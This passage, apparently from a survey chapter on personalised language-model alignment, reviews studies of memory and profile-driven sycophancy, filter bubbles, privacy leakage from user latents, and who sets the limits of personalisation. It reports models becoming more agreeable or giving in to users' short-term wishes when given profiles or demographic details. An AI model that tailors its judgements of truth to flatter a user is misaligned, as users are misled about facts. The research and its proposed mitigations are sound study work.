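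Personal information did not increase agreement in every test. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) links memory profiles to more agreement in several models, but not in Llama 4 Scout, possibly because it was bad at building profiles. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, tested nine models and found that personal information did not systematically increase agreement with wrong answers to factual questions. Agreement depended instead on whether the user challenged the model. Kelley and Riedl assigned their fictional profiles at random, so their test resembles the case in the table where another user's profile made little difference, and their findings are compatible with that study. A profile may be risky mainly when it fits the false belief.

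The effect also depends on the kind of conversation. Kelley and Riedl found that when users asked for personal advice, responses written with a profile were warmer and more hedged than those written without one, but were more accepting of the user's view of the problem in only 27% of comparisons. The models used the profile to question that view. In debates, responses written with a profile were more open to the user's position in about 70% of comparisons.

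In a further test, a simulated user had a long-term goal and an immediate wish that conflicted with it. Over ten rounds of argument, a user profile alone made no significant difference to how often the model gave in to the wish. Arguments based on the user's supposed personal experience multiplied the odds of giving in by about 4.6. The test used only one model, but it shows how giving a user what she asks for now can work against what she wants overall.

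These results favour personalising how a model communicates while keeping its judgments of truth the same for all users. A developer could limit the personal reward to qualities such as tone and length, and score accuracy separately. But base functions learned from comparisons may mix tone with accuracy if warm answers in the data also tend to agree with the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest withholding the user's profile from chat models with memory when a question calls for factual correction. *PersistBench* (2026) similarly counts memory as a cause of sycophancy only when a good answer should not depend on the user's beliefs.

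### Narrowing what a user sees

Personalisation can also exaggerate a mild preference. Suppose a user picks articles from one political perspective 62% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.5. With β at 1 and an even mix at the start, training makes that perspective about 1.6 times as common as the other. If the developer uses each trained policy as the reference for the next round, the ratio reaches 20 to 1 after six rounds. The user then gets that perspective 95% of the time, although her preference never changed, and sees fewer comparisons that could correct the model.

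Dong and colleagues name filter bubbles and polarisation among the risks of personalisation, but do not measure them. A developer can limit these risks by always starting from the original reference policy and including some responses that the user's reward model does not favour.

### What a profile reveals and assumes

A user latent can reveal things the user never said. Suppose 10% of users belong to a certain religion, and 80% of them choose a religious message of comfort over a secular one, compared with 20% of other users. Someone who makes this choice three times has an 88% probability of belonging to the religion, if the choices are otherwise independent.

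The entries of a latent have no labels, but anyone who has both the latent and the reward model can find out what they imply by using the model to score a religious and a secular message for that user. Storing two weights instead of a thousand-entry latent reveals less, but even one weight can be sensitive if it tracks religion or politics. Users can correct a written persona, but it is also easier for an intruder to read. In tests in *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*, the effect of memory on privacy failures depended partly on whether the stored memories contained explicit personal information, which is a reason to store less of that information.

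A model that knows little about a user may rely on a stereotype. In the earlier example with two groups, a single answer gave a 64% probability that a new user belonged to the first. Hard assignment would treat her as a member of that group, which would be wrong for more than a third of such users. Suppose a detailed answer has a reward 1 point higher than a short one for the first group, and 3 points lower for the second. If the two groups' rewards are comparable, the detailed answer's expected reward for this user is about 0.45 points lower, so a developer who accounts for the uncertainty would give her the short one.

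Matching a new user with a similar existing user does not solve the problem. Dong and colleagues gave new PersonalLLM users the reward model of the existing user whose preferences were closest, and that model predicted their choices only slightly better than a shared model did.

Demographic facts can affect a model's behaviour even when they give no information about what the user wants. Kelley and Riedl gave one model, Qwen 3, only a user's demographic details before she disagreed with it in a debate. In 83.5% of comparisons, its response was more open to her position than its response without those details, compared with 50% when the added text was neutral. A safer design starts every user with the shared reward model and moves away from it only as her own answers accumulate. PReF's penalty on large weights has a similar effect, because it keeps the personal part of the reward small at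 first.

### Who sets the bounds?

These risks are the argument for bounded personalisation, in which users can adjust a model only within limits that apply to everyone. Dong and colleagues, citing Kirk's work on the benefits, risks and bounds of personalised alignment, describe the central challenge as balancing the benefits and risks. The argument is strongest when the harm would fall on other people, because a user cannot consent for them.

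The opposing argument is that a uniform model also reflects particular values. Dong and colleagues object that a small group of researchers and organisations now decides what models should aim for, and cite evidence that standard RLHF favours the views of Western, highly educated people. On this view, personalisation gives some of that power back to users, so every rule that applies to all users reduces their share of it.

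Few people on either side would let a user switch off a ban on help with building weapons. They are more likely to disagree about requests like the one for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. If the developer trains a common safety reward on pooled comparisons, the majority's view of such requests will usually prevail, so the problems of a single reward model remain, though for fewer questions. If the developer writes the rule, its own view prevails. Letting each user decide is not neutral either, because it treats how people discipline animals as a matter of personal taste.
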